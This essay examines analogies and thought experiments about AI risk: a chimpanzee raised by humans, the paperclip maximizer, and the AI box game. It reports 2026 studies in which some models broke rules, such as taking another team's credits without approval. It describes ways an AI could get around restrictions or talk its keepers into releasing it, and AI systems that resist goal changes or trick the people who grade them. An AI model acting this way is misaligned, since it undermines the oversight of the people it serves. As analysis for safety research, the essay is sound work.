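Bayes' theorem shows how strong the direct evidence has to be for the comparison to stop mattering. The odds of a claim after some evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the view that analogies mainly help set the odds before the evidence.

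Suppose a reassuring comparison leads one person to put the chance that a certain kind of AI is dangerous at 10%, and a frightening one leads another person to put it at 90%. If they then see evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if the AI is dangerous than if it is safe, they end up at 99.1% and 99.99%, and the comparisons hardly matter. If the evidence is only three times more likely, they end up at 25% and 96%.

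So the war example shows less than it seems to. Tests of a current model may provide very strong evidence about that model but much weaker evidence about a more capable one that nobody has built, which in that respect is more like the next war than the present one. The essay's author recalls expecting in 2015 that any AI capable of intelligent behaviour would have easily observable goals, as intelligent animals do. Language models then held intelligent conversations with little sign of pursuing goals. That was a fair reason to drop the comparison with animals for those models, but it may not be a good reason to drop it for systems that developers train to act on their own. Even so, a current AI system is a much closer comparison for a future one than an animal or a war is.

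### A chimpanzee or a golden retriever

Barnett's main example comes from an 80,000 Hours interview with Ajeya Cotra, who then worked on AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. When the interviewer, Wiblin, asked for helpful ways to picture AI, Cotra mentioned people who raise a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. She said the animal may be charming, but it remains alien to them, and however well they raise it, "it could just tear off your face when it's an adult". She described chimpanzees that lived with people for years and went on walks and to the shops with them, until one day something frightened the chimpanzees and they killed the person who had been like a parent to them.

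Barnett asks why Cotra chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been just as valid. A retriever also grows up among people who encourage good behaviour, and it usually becomes a safe and affectionate adult. To compare the two animals, we need the target argument, which might go like this:

1. Developers train an AI by rewarding its behaviour, and do not choose its motives directly.
2. An AI can behave well throughout training and still have motives that its developers don't want.
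3. If it becomes powerful enough, it may act on those motives in ways that people can't stop.
4. Therefore an AI that behaves well in training may be dangerous later.

One chimpanzee is enough to support premise 2 if the premise means only that such a thing is possible, and Barnett agrees that the comparison works for that purpose. The comparison can't establish that a well-behaved AI will probably turn dangerous, because one animal doesn't show what usually happens when people raise animals of many kinds. The retriever likewise shows only that an upbringing can go well.

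Coverage is a problem for both animals. Readers already know that a tame chimpanzee is still a wild animal and that retrievers are friendly, so the choice of animal settles whether there are dangerous motives underneath the good behaviour, which is what people disagree about in the case of AI. Neither animal is much help with premise 3, because a chimpanzee can kill its owner but can't overpower everyone else. Both stories also leave out deception. The chimpanzee wasn't pretending to be tame, whereas much of Cotra's interview concerns AI systems that learn to trick the people who grade them.

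The mechanisms behind the animals' behaviour also differ from AI training. Evolution gave chimpanzees their capacity for violence long before anyone brought one home, and affection didn't remove it. An AI has no wild ancestors, but it learns a great deal from human writing, and it is reasonable to ask whether later training removes unwanted tendencies or only hides them. That argument doesn't depend on the comparison with chimpanzees. The retriever is friendly because breeders chose friendly dogs for many generations. Developers also select for behaviour they like, but the breeders had the advantage of being much more intelligent than their dogs.

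The substitution test weakens the analogy most, because changing the animal reverses the impression. Cotra compares AI to an animal because training is a search that developers don't fully understand, which she thinks is more like breeding or raising something than like programming Google Maps. This is a good reason to prefer animals to Google Maps as a comparison, but it applies to retrievers as much as to chimpanzees.

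There are arguments for each animal. People have domesticated very few species, so anyone who compares AI to a dog is choosing a rare success. But gradient descent is more like selective breeding than like taking in a wild animal. Neither point is decisive, and the argument is now about how AI training works, as it should have been from the start.

A test of how a trained model behaves in unfamiliar situations should count as far stronger evidence than either animal. A model that behaves badly in such a test supports premise 2 better than the chimpanzee does, because it is at least an AI.

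The chimpanzee example still has a modest use. Leong points out that many people compare AI to a child and assume it will turn out moral if its makers treat it well. The example is a fair answer to them because it shows that good treatment isn't always enough. Barnett accepts that appearances can be deceiving but wants evidence that they are deceiving in this case, which the example can't provide.

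### Doing without comparisons

Barnett's broader advice is to rely much less on analogies and argue in detail about AI itself. He expects AI systems to develop inside human society, learn from human data, fill roles that people made for them, and improve gradually under increasing regulation. The post describes this picture without arguing for it, though he calls it a "straightforward extrapolation" of trends in 2024. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is a longer answer to people who think the three writers' work on AI will destroy the world.

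David Manheim replied under the 2024 post that this kind of extrapolation is "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". The systems Barnett describes don't exist yet, so Barnett is also guessing about something unfamiliar from something familiar. Calling the extrapolation "straightforward" assumes that a steady continuation is more natural than an exponential or sudden change. Manheim thinks an open analogy is better in one way, because everyone can see the argument.

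That is a fair criticism of Barnett's picture, which has no numbers and makes few checkable predictions, but it is less convincing against extrapolation in general. Someone who measures a trend for several years and projects it forward can later measure the error and improve the method. There is no obvious equivalent for the chimpanzee. But a forecaster still has to explain what has been driving the trend and why it will continue, which is the mechanism test again.

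Leong's worry is more practical. Most people need something concrete, so anyone who gives up analogies will struggle to persuade them. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* answers that a bad analogy gives people only the feeling of understanding. Its author admits to having no better comparison for AI training than evolution, and recommends using none. Someone who asks what movement in space is like, if it isn't like movement through air, may just have to learn how it works. The recommendation is probably too strict for a first conversation, where a comparison can at least explain the worry about AI, but it is good advice for anyone trying to decide whether that worry is justified.

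### Two objections to the tests

A critic might say that the tests defeat their own purpose, because a scenario that matched the real case perfectly would be no use. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* notes that nobody would gain anything by comparing two things that were alike in every way. Sartori raises a similar difficulty for Nersessian's account of thought experiments as mental models: if someone already knows the structure of the real system, and only the structure matters, why would they need the thought experiment?

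The tests require a scenario to match the real case only in structure, and a scenario is often useful because it is simpler in every other respect. People can also know which features matter to an outcome without knowing what the outcome will be. Suppose a used car's price depends only on its make, age, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. Two cars that are the same in all these respects will sell for the same price, but a buyer who knows this still has to find out what one of them sold for before pricing the other.

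The objection is partly right, because a scenario becomes less important as people learn more. Once someone has established a general rule and shown that it applies to real AI systems, the conclusion follows without the scenario. The scenario may still help explain the rule, as Newton's cannon helps explain orbits.

It is also possible that no scenario could pass. Kovarik and colleagues raise this problem for their own method. Each added element complicates a model, and one that represents every premise about human extinction may be impossible to solve. The alternative is to run experiments, but these might require building more and more powerful AI, which is dangerous if the risk is real. The researchers take no position on whether it is real, but they worry that current scientific methods may be unable to tell.

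They suggest breaking the question into parts that are each simple enough to study. For instance, people could use one model to study whether developers can specify a goal well, and another to study whether an AI could get around the restrictions developers put on it. This works only if the parts are independent. An AI's goals may affect how hard it tries to get around its restrictions, and if so, the two answers can't simply be combined.

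A short scenario that represents a single premise may still support that premise well, as long as the people who tell it support the rest of the argument in other ways.

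## The paperclip maximizer

The paperclip story is awkward to test because people have used it for several different arguments. The machine and its paperclips stay much the same, but the tellings differ in how the machine got its goal and in what the listener should conclude.

### One story, several arguments

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) uses the story twice in six pages. It first appears in a list of ways in which a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, would differ from other inventions. One is that it need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom thought it perfectly possible for such a machine to want only to make as many paperclips as possible, and to resist any attempt to change that goal. He added that a superintelligence could equally well want only to serve humanity and have no wish to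 rebel. People project human motives onto such a machine if they expect it to resent its servitude or to realize that paperclips are pointless.

Bostrom uses the story a second time when discussing whether to speed up or delay the development of superintelligence. A well-meaning team of programmers makes "a big mistake" in designing the machine's goals, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. Here Bostrom is describing how a disaster could happen, whereas the first time he claimed only that a certain kind of mind could exist. People who now cite the story as a reason to stop may be surprised by his conclusion that the safest course seemed to be to build superintelligence, with great care, "as soon as possible". He reasoned that somebody would probably build it sooner or later, and that it could protect us from other dangers, such as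 weapons based on nanotechnology.

By 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out, the story was also being used to make other points. The journalist Angela Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reported that Bostrom had created it to expose our habit of picturing superintelligent machines as particularly clever maths nerds. Another version gives the machine a goal that looks safe because it has a limit. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) describes an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps checking and eventually converts the whole solar system into equipment for counting them more accurately. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the relevant chapter of the book, gives the same reasoning for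 a goal of only ten paperclips. Once the ten seem to exist, the AI always gains more by becoming surer of them than by stopping. The target argument is that a limit on the goal does not limit the resources an AI will use to pursue it.

According to LessWrong's page *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Eliezer Yudkowsky first mentioned the machine on a mailing list for extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts, and has since said that he meant it to illustrate inner misalignment. In his account, the developers tried to give the AI a goal other than making paperclips, but it ended up with one that looks completely arbitrary to people. Many readers had understood the story as outer misalignment, in which somebody asks for paperclips and gets far too many.

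The page's new name for the machine, "squiggle maximizer", discourages that reading. Such a machine fills the universe with molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips. A stationery company might well order paperclips, but nobody would order these squiggles. Their tiny size also makes some sense, because an AI that scores a point for every object has a reason to make the objects as small as it can.

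It is hard to tell which lesson came first. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defined inner alignment sixteen years after Bostrom's paper, but people could have had the idea before it had a name. Bostrom's phrase about a mistake in designing the goals sounds more like outer misalignment, though it is vague enough to cover both.

The difference matters because the same evidence can count against one version and not the other, so two people arguing about the paperclip maximizer may be arguing about different versions. Suppose a chatbot understands that a customer who asks for paperclips wants a box of them, not as many as possible. That is evidence against the version with the careless order. It is hardly any evidence against the squiggle version, because a squiggle maximizer would also understand what people wanted but pursue squiggles anyway. The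 remedies differ too. Writing better goals would help with outer misalignment, but it would do little for a system that learns a different goal from the one its developers wrote.

### The four-premise argument

Kovarik and colleagues wrote out an argument that makes the story's assumptions easier to find. Its conclusion is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They call this the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", after the principle from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target. It is weak because it concerns only unlimited optimisation. Someone can accept it and still doubt that anybody could build a system powerful enough for it to matter. The argument has four premises:

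1. Attempts to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of basic physics.
2. An AI with a wrongly specified goal will have reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take apart almost anything for resources.
3. Disruption on an extreme scale would kill everyone, because people need their bodies and their environment. People would also object well before that point, which might give the AI a reason to get rid of them first.
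4. Restrictions on what the AI may do will fail if it is powerful enough, because the world offers so many ways around them.

The example for premise 4 is a robot with orders to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act on its behalf, or build a second robot without those orders. It could rub out the chalk, or damage its own cameras so it can't see the line. It might also use a trick its makers never thought of.

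As in the rocket example, each premise has a condition that a model or story must meet. Kovarik and colleagues call these conditions NC1 to NC4.

The paperclip story does best on NC2 and NC3. NC2 requires a world in which the AI can modify or dismantle virtually anything. Gather Town, an online venue for virtual conferences, fails because the objects in it are inert. The paperclip story passes because its AI dismantles everything. NC3 requires an outcome that represents human extinction. The paperclip story has one, but a boat-racing game doesn't, even if a crash might kill the captain. The story's main achievement is to make clear that a machine could kill everyone without hating people, because they and everything they eat contain useful material.

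NC1 requires that a scenario not treat the things people care about as basic elements with built-in meanings. The paperclip story passes in the sense that its people are ordinary physical people. But it gives no reason to believe premise 1, because it begins after the mistake and doesn't show anyone trying and failing to write down human values.

The thought experiment also assumes that the machine can always identify exactly what counts as a paperclip, and pursues nothing else, however thoroughly it rebuilds the world. Developers who could give a machine such a precise and lasting goal would already have solved part of the problem that premise 1 describes. The squiggle version avoids this difficulty because nobody had to define a squiggle.

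NC4 requires at least one way around restrictions. The scenario might contain other agents who respond flexibly to the AI, as in the strategy game Diplomacy when smart humans play it, but not in *The Sims*. It might let the AI copy itself. The restrictions might exist inside the scenario's world, where the AI can tamper with them. Or that world might work in ways the designers don't know about. The paperclip story takes place in our own world, so all four are available. But most tellings skip the contest between the machine and the people who want to stop it, and describe the machine as unstoppable, which assumes premise 4.

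So the story supports premises 2 and 3 but assumes premises 1 and 4. Critics mostly dispute 1 and 4, which may be why the story rarely changes their minds.

Kovarik and colleagues also point out that naive stories about AI with a single goal tend to treat the definition of that goal as if it existed "somewhere outside of the universe". A real machine would have to store its goal, or a running count of its paperclips, on a physical device. It might discover that changing the number is much easier than making paperclips, which AI researchers call wireheading. The machine might still be dangerous, because it might seize resources to protect the device and keep it running as long as possible. But that disaster would differ from the one in the usual story, which excludes wireheading without giving a reason.

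### Counting to a million

The AI with the limited goal never stops because each further check slightly raises its chance of success. Suppose its goal has a value of 1 if exactly a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. It has made and counted them, and it puts the chance of a miscount at one in a million. Each further check halves the remaining chance, because the AI can correct any mistake it finds. After n checks, the chance that the number is still wrong is 10⁻⁶/2ⁿ. Before the nth check it was twice that, so the nth check raises the chance of success by 10⁻⁶/2ⁿ.

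This improvement soon becomes tiny, but it never reaches zero. If making another check has no downside, it is always worth doing, and so is building any new equipment that allows more checks.

Now suppose each check uses resources worth one billionth as much as the goal. The ninth check improves the chance of success by 10⁻⁶/512, or about 1.95 billionths, so it is worth making. The tenth improves it by 10⁻⁶/1,024, or about 0.98 billionths, which is worth less than the resources it uses. The AI makes nine checks and stops, leaving a chance of about one in 512 million that the count is wrong.

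The number of checks depends little on how much the AI loses by making each one. If that loss were a thousand times smaller, the AI would stop after nineteen checks. It would go on forever only if the loss were exactly zero. In the story the loss is zero because the AI values nothing except its one goal, so it can use up time, energy and planets without losing anything it cares about. That assumption produces the disaster, and without it the AI's uncertainty about its count would have very little effect.

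The story is still useful, because somebody has to give the AI those other values. A person counting paperclips already wants to eat, avoid boredom and preserve the solar system, without an employer having to specify any of this. The drawbacks an AI takes into account depend on its goals. If its developers penalize it for using electricity but forget to penalize it for demolishing a town, it may prefer a check that demolishes a town but uses less electricity, which is the same problem as in premise 1. But the calculation also gives some reason for optimism, since a penalty that is wrong by a factor of a thousand still stops the counting, provided it applies to every resource the AI might use.

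Language models sometimes keep searching after they have a good enough answer. *SimulCost* (2026) is a benchmark that measures how efficiently language models use computation when they run physics simulations. Experts who read the models' reasoning found cases in which a model had a sufficiently accurate result early on and kept searching for the best one, although its instructions made clear that every attempt used more computation. They classed this as a misunderstanding of the instructions. They also found the opposite mistake, in which a model stopped as soon as it had an acceptable result and missed a way to get it with less computation. Models that make both mistakes are bad at judging when to stop, which is a much more ordinary fault than pursuing certainty without limit.

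### Would a real AI have a goal like this?

The legal scholar Peter Salib and a co-author argue in AI Frontiers that today's systems do not fit the story. They distinguish a modest form of the orthogonality thesis from a much stronger one, which treats an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, only a few of which are compatible with human survival. Language models don't look like random draws, because they learn to imitate human writing and mostly behave in recognisably human ways. They have also become excellent at reasoning without becoming maximizers of anything. Salib and his co-author find it hard to imagine Claude 4 or GPT-5 neurotically recounting paperclips and consuming the world in the process.

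That last remark is also a thought experiment. What people find hard to imagine depends on which AI they have in mind, and a friendly conversation with a chatbot is weak evidence of what a far more powerful system would do with a factory.

Salib and the co-author raise a better objection to their own argument, which is that a second phase of training may move a model away from any human-like goals it learned by imitation. This phase rewards reasoning models for correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as math problems. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different things and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and other board games, learned in a very similar way, and some of its strategies are almost incomprehensible to people.

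They also think that a human-like AI could be dangerous because it is human-like. People with normal motives fight wars over scarce resources, and people and AI systems might do the same. They propose letting sufficiently capable AI systems own property, make contracts and bring certain lawsuits, so that both sides have something to gain from peace. A paperclip maximizer illustrates this danger poorly because the danger does not depend on strange goals.

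In a July 2024 post, *A simple case for extreme inner misalignment*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out an argument for expecting strange goals. He presented it as a version of Yudkowsky's view, without endorsing it. In this argument, a mind finds more compact ways to represent what it knows as it becomes more intelligent, much as astronomers replaced long tables of planetary positions with a few equations. It also represents its goals, so those should become simpler too. Human values are complicated, whereas a very simple goal might be to make as many copies as possible of one small pattern, as a squiggle maximizer does.

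This argument gives a reason why squiggles might appear, which the story does not. The doubtful step is the move from knowledge to goals. A compact theory of the planets is useful because it still predicts where they will be. But if an agent that values friendship, curiosity and music comes to value only a molecular pattern, it has different goals, not a shorter description of the old ones. Bostrom argued in the 2003 paper that a rational agent would avoid such a change, because it would judge the change by its current goals. The simplification would have to happen during training, before the agent could prevent it.

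In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's goals are random and examines whether disaster would then be likely. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. Gallow represents each possible set of desires as a function that gives a number to every way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes Sia likes better. Gallow then spreads probability over all these functions, describes a decision, and asks which option Sia would choose if she were perfectly rational. If she has n options, an option counts as "convergent" when her chance of choosing it is better than 1/n. This is a low bar, since with ten options an 11% chance would be enough.

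Gallow finds no general bias towards most of the means on Bostrom's list, including survival, self-improvement, new technology and gathering resources. Sia, Gallow's hypothetical agent, does lean towards choices that leave less to chance, which gives a little support to the example of the paperclip counter. She also leans towards keeping her present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and towards choices that give her more choices later. Gallow concludes that these tendencies support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

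Much of the disagreement comes from confusing what would be useful to have with what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow do all sorts of things, but Gallow isn't trying to become one, because it would take too much time and might well fail. People often make this mistake when they claim that an AI "will be incentivised" to acquire power. Some reply that a superintelligence could get resources so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter to it. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about Sia's desires.

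Another of Gallow's examples helps test which details of the thought experiment matter. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, she has no reason to hoard resources or take your atoms, because that would delay the milk. Replacing the paperclips with something worthwhile does not prevent catastrophe in the same way. In an example on LessWrong's page, an AI eliminates cancer by instantly vaporising everyone who could get it. The argument therefore depends on the goal of making "as many as possible", whereas the choice of paperclips is arbitrary. The milk-fetching agent could still hit pedestrians, since nothing in its goal would make it brake for them, but this would not end the world.

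Tarsney (2025) partly defends instrumental convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which also uses decision theory. The paper concludes that the claim contains at least some truth but may not predict much, though it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. The paperclip machine is such an agent, but only because the story assumes premise 4.

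Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a paperclip machine that resists new goals "with all its might" must have some further motive, which the storyteller would have to explain.

Random goals are a poor model of a commercial AI's goals, because a company wants an AI that will finish long and difficult projects. Money and computing power help with most of those projects. A trained AI could therefore be either safer or more dangerous than Sia. Gallow recommends less speculation and more careful empirical work.

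### Tests on language models

Several groups did such work in 2026. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) measured how often AI models break rules when doing so would help them finish a task. They gave ten models seven computing tasks that a remote office worker might do. In one, a team's cloud service is about to slow down because its budget is too small. The model can cut the team's usage and ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the required approval. Each task had eight variants, and each model attempted every variant three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Software then checked the state of the computer after each run, so the result didn't depend on the model's own account of what it had done.

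The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or about 5%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The models took it in 4 of 210 runs in the basic variant, and in 37 of 210 when the researchers made it impossible to finish the task by the official route. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In two other variants the models had permission to take the shortcut, and they took it far more often when it was useful than when it wasn't.

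This is good evidence for a small part of the paperclip story. Some models do override what people have told them when that helps with a goal, and they do it more often when it matters more to the goal. But they did so to finish the task they had been given. The researchers confirmed on review that the model was pursuing its task in 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of those it had tried the official route first. They found no sign of coherent planning against the users.

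In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs of the blocked variant. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4, and so did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. A reminder of company policy would have no effect on a paperclip maximizer. But all the tasks had a definite end, so the tests can't show what a model would do with a goal it could always pursue further.

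Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes this sort of behaviour more common, as Salib and the co-author feared. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. They gave sixteen of these copies the same 76 prompts from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark by Yufei He and colleagues that covers behaviours such as deception, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour. In one prompt, the model is in charge of a climate conference that influential sceptics might disrupt, and has to describe its plans, including any steps that people "may not immediately notice". A different AI model then judged whether each answer showed instrumental reasoning.

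The copy trained only on example answers showed the behavior in 25% of its responses. The rate rose to 38% after further training on which of two answers is better. During reinforcement learning, the next stage, it reached 46% at step 200 and then fell, ending at 12%. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 36% after the first stage to 22% after the last, though the researchers didn't test the stages in between.

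The rate was already 38% when reinforcement learning began, so the peak was only six prompts higher, out of 76. A second AI judge also agreed with the first on just 55% of the answers at that point. The later decline is much clearer, from 35 prompts at the peak to 9 at the end, so reinforcement learning ended up reducing the behaviour in this model.

That is evidence against a general rule that reinforcement learning turns imitators into maximizers. But Alparslan and colleagues note that problems in mathematics and coding give a model little direct reason to acquire resources or deceive anyone. Training on long tasks that involve money or other people might have a different effect. They also caution that a model may have become less likely to express such reasoning without losing it.

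Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a more basic question. When AI fails, does it look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal at all? They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same squared error, but all from variance, because its average answer is correct. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". A paperclip maximizer would score close to zero, because it makes the same mistake every time.

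The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent, though about as accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

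In another experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. This is a simple laboratory version of an AI with one fixed goal. As the models got bigger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned which goal to pursue sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

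Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like a paperclip maximizer. One theoretical reason they give is that systems that optimise a fixed goal are extremely rare among all systems that change over time. This argument has the same weakness as treating an AI's goals as a random draw, because developers don't choose systems at random. They have strong commercial reasons to build AI that can stick to a task for a long time.

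The experiments are better evidence, but they measure the share of errors that are inconsistent, not the number that are consistent. Suppose that in a new model, the error due to bias falls from 6 to 1 and the error due to variance falls from 4 to 3. Its error-incoherence rises from 40% to 75%, though both kinds of error fell. The models tested also all came out in 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

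The most important limitation is that the tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues don't think anyone had specified the goals badly. When a goal is badly specified, they worry that this error would come to dominate as models improve, because greater capability reduces the other errors but not this one. Variance is also easier to remove than bias. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged, although this is rarely possible when an AI takes actions in the world that it can't undo. Making a system more reliable in this way would reduce its random failures, but a system with the wrong goal, like the one programmers build by mistake in Bostrom's 2003 thought experiment, would pursue that goal more consistently.

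## The AI in a box

The AI box scenario is about the struggle between a machine and the people who want to stop it, which most versions of the paperclip story leave out. An extremely capable AI runs on a sealed computer. Its only contact with the world is a text conversation with a human keeper, and it tries to talk the keeper into releasing it.

The scenario began as a reply to a safety proposal. In 2002, some people who discussed advanced AI online thought that developers could keep a new AI sealed off until they were convinced it was safe. Their argument went roughly like this:

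1. A sealed AI can affect the outside world only by sending text to its keeper.
2. A keeper who has resolved not to release the AI can always refuse, whatever it writes.
3. Therefore developers can safely run a sealed AI, even one that would be dangerous outside.

Yudkowsky disputed premise 2. He thought a mind much faster and better than a human one would make the keeper want to release it. People replied that they couldn't imagine anything such a mind could write that would change their decision. Yudkowsky offered to test this by holding a real conversation.

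### Two conversations in 2002

Yudkowsky played the AI, and someone who doubted that an AI could persuade them to let it out played the keeper. They talked in a private text chat. The keeper could firmly resolve in advance to refuse, but had to keep talking for at least two hours. If the keeper hadn't released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky would pay a small sum.

Nathan Russell played the keeper in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean did so in July, with $20 at stake. Both released the AI. Yudkowsky later told a mailing list that persuading McFadzean took about four hours. A keeper had to listen for at least two hours, and the AI player could continue for as long as the keeper was willing to stay.

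The players agreed to reveal only the outcome. Yudkowsky expected anyone who read a transcript to say that they would never have fallen for it. He thought that if they didn't know what had happened to the keeper, they couldn't "argue themselves into believing it wouldn't happen to them". *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) describes a later game, and one reader reacted as Yudkowsky expected, commenting that they would never do what that keeper did if they were worried that the AI might be unfriendly. But secrecy also prevents anyone from finding out why Russell and McFadzean gave in.

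Yudkowsky (2002) gave the test a modest purpose in the mailing-list message *Re: AI-Box Experiments*. People kept saying that nothing could persuade them, and he wanted to show that they were wrong. On his web page about the test, he calls its results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

A year later, in the 2003 paper that introduced the paperclip machine, Bostrom used the test to support a larger claim. He wrote that a superintelligence on an isolated computer "might be able to break out" by persuading its handlers to release it. He added that there is "even some preliminary experimental evidence that this would be the case", citing only Yudkowsky's page. The evidence was two conversations between humans. Bostrom presumably reasoned that a superintelligence could do whatever a clever human could. That is fair, but it supports his claim only if the human succeeded under conditions like those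 in a real laboratory.

### Later games

Yudkowsky played three more games after people began offering him thousands of dollars. He won one, lost the next two and then stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

The best-documented player after Yudkowsky is Tuxedage, a LessWrong forum member who finished 2013 with three wins and three losses as the AI. Before two of the losses, the keepers estimated the AI's chances of winning at 2% and less than 1%, while Tuxedage estimated them at 90% and 85%. One of these keepers, Alexei, paid $300 to play and initially complained that it wasn't that hard to say no. Both keepers thought afterwards that they had come close to losing.

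People still play the game. Datawitch (2024), in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, describes agreeing to play against a housemate, believing that losing was impossible, and then releasing the AI after about four hours. No money was at stake, and the players hadn't announced the game publicly in advance.

Yudkowsky and Tuxedage won six of their eleven games between them, but they were unusually skilled and well prepared, so we can't conclude that an AI player has a 55% chance of winning. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage advises keepers that they should win by default, and describes wins for the AI as the exception. Games that the keeper wins also make dull stories, so people may not report them. A commenter on Datawitch's post had won as the keeper without reporting it, and wondered how many others had done the same. We can't calculate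 how often the AI wins because nobody knows how many games people have played.

### How the rules compare with a real laboratory

Yudkowsky wrote down a full set of rules after the second game. Some of them are a good match for the disputed claim, made by people who said they could always say no. The keeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so the AI player can't win by tricking someone into typing the wrong words. The AI player may promise anything within the story but can't offer real bribes or make real threats. The keeper may be as illogical as they like, drop out of character or keep refusing. Requiring a knowing release also makes the game harder for the AI player than a real escape might be, since a real AI could benefit from a keeper's mistake.

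Other rules remove protections that a laboratory could have. The only keeper may not talk to real friends during the game or insist that the AI persuade a committee. If the keeper asks for a week to think, the week passes only in the story, and the conversation continues at once. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game that the AI's side lost, and a reader commented that they would often tell a real AI they needed to sleep on it and ask some other smart people.

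The keeper also can't arrange to destroy the AI's hardware as soon as the AI asks for freedom, at least until the minimum time is over. Yudkowsky needed some such rule, because a keeper who ended the conversation immediately wouldn't be testing whether the AI could persuade the keeper to release it. But a laboratory could shut its AI down at the first sign of trouble.

The most important difference is that in the game, the AI player decides the results of any test, including what the keeper finds when inspecting the AI's source code or trying out something it has invented. Yudkowsky's reason was that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its own code and disguise its thoughts. That may be true, but a large part of the dispute about keeping such an AI sealed is whether people could check it independently. The rule assumes they couldn't, so it fails the coverage test. The keeper can still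 refuse to be impressed by the results, which makes the assumption less damaging.

Alexei worried about this rule and persuaded Tuxedage to let the keeper decide the facts instead. Alexei won, and later felt sure that Tuxedage would have won under the original rules. This suggests that control over the facts helps the AI player a great deal, though it is only one person's guess about one game.

It is less clear which side the low stakes favour. A keeper in the game knows that releasing the AI will hurt nobody, which may make giving in easier. Hal Finney, who was on the mailing list in 2002, asked what the first two keepers had imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He suggested publicly questioning future keepers before the game to show how committed they were, and Yudkowsky liked the idea. But a real keeper would also have real reasons to release the AI, such as the prospect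 of curing diseases. A large bet doesn't reproduce this conflict, because it gives the keeper a reason to refuse even when releasing the AI would be best for the people in the story.

The time limit probably favours the keeper. Datawitch found four hours exhausting and pointed out that a real keeper might have to do this full time.

### Is isolation insufficient or useless?

The games are most convincing as evidence that somebody can persuade a determined keeper. Premise 2 is that a keeper can *always* refuse, so one genuine exception refutes it, however many games the AI loses. But the exceptions may not be genuine. A keeper might give in because nothing is at stake, or to make people take the dangers of AI more seriously, and we can't rule this out because the transcripts are secret. Some later players let an outsider read the conversation, and one of these readers confirmed that Tuxedage's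 first win followed the rules. That makes cheating less likely but doesn't explain why the keeper gave in.

A stronger conclusion is that isolation alone isn't enough to make a dangerous AI safe. This follows if the laboratory relies on one person's refusal and the AI is at least as persuasive as the people who won the game. Even a small chance of success adds up if the AI can keep trying. If it has a 1% chance of persuading its keeper each day, the chance that it succeeds at least once in a year is

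1 − 0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 97%.

If three keepers had to agree on the same day, and the AI had a separate 1% chance with each, its chance of success would be one in a million per day, or about 0.04% over the year. Real keepers would be less independent, because they would hear similar arguments from the same AI and talk to each other. The true figure would be somewhere between this one and the figure for a single keeper, but we can't work out where from the games. Yudkowsky listed committees as a variant for others to try, since he didn't have time to run such games himself.

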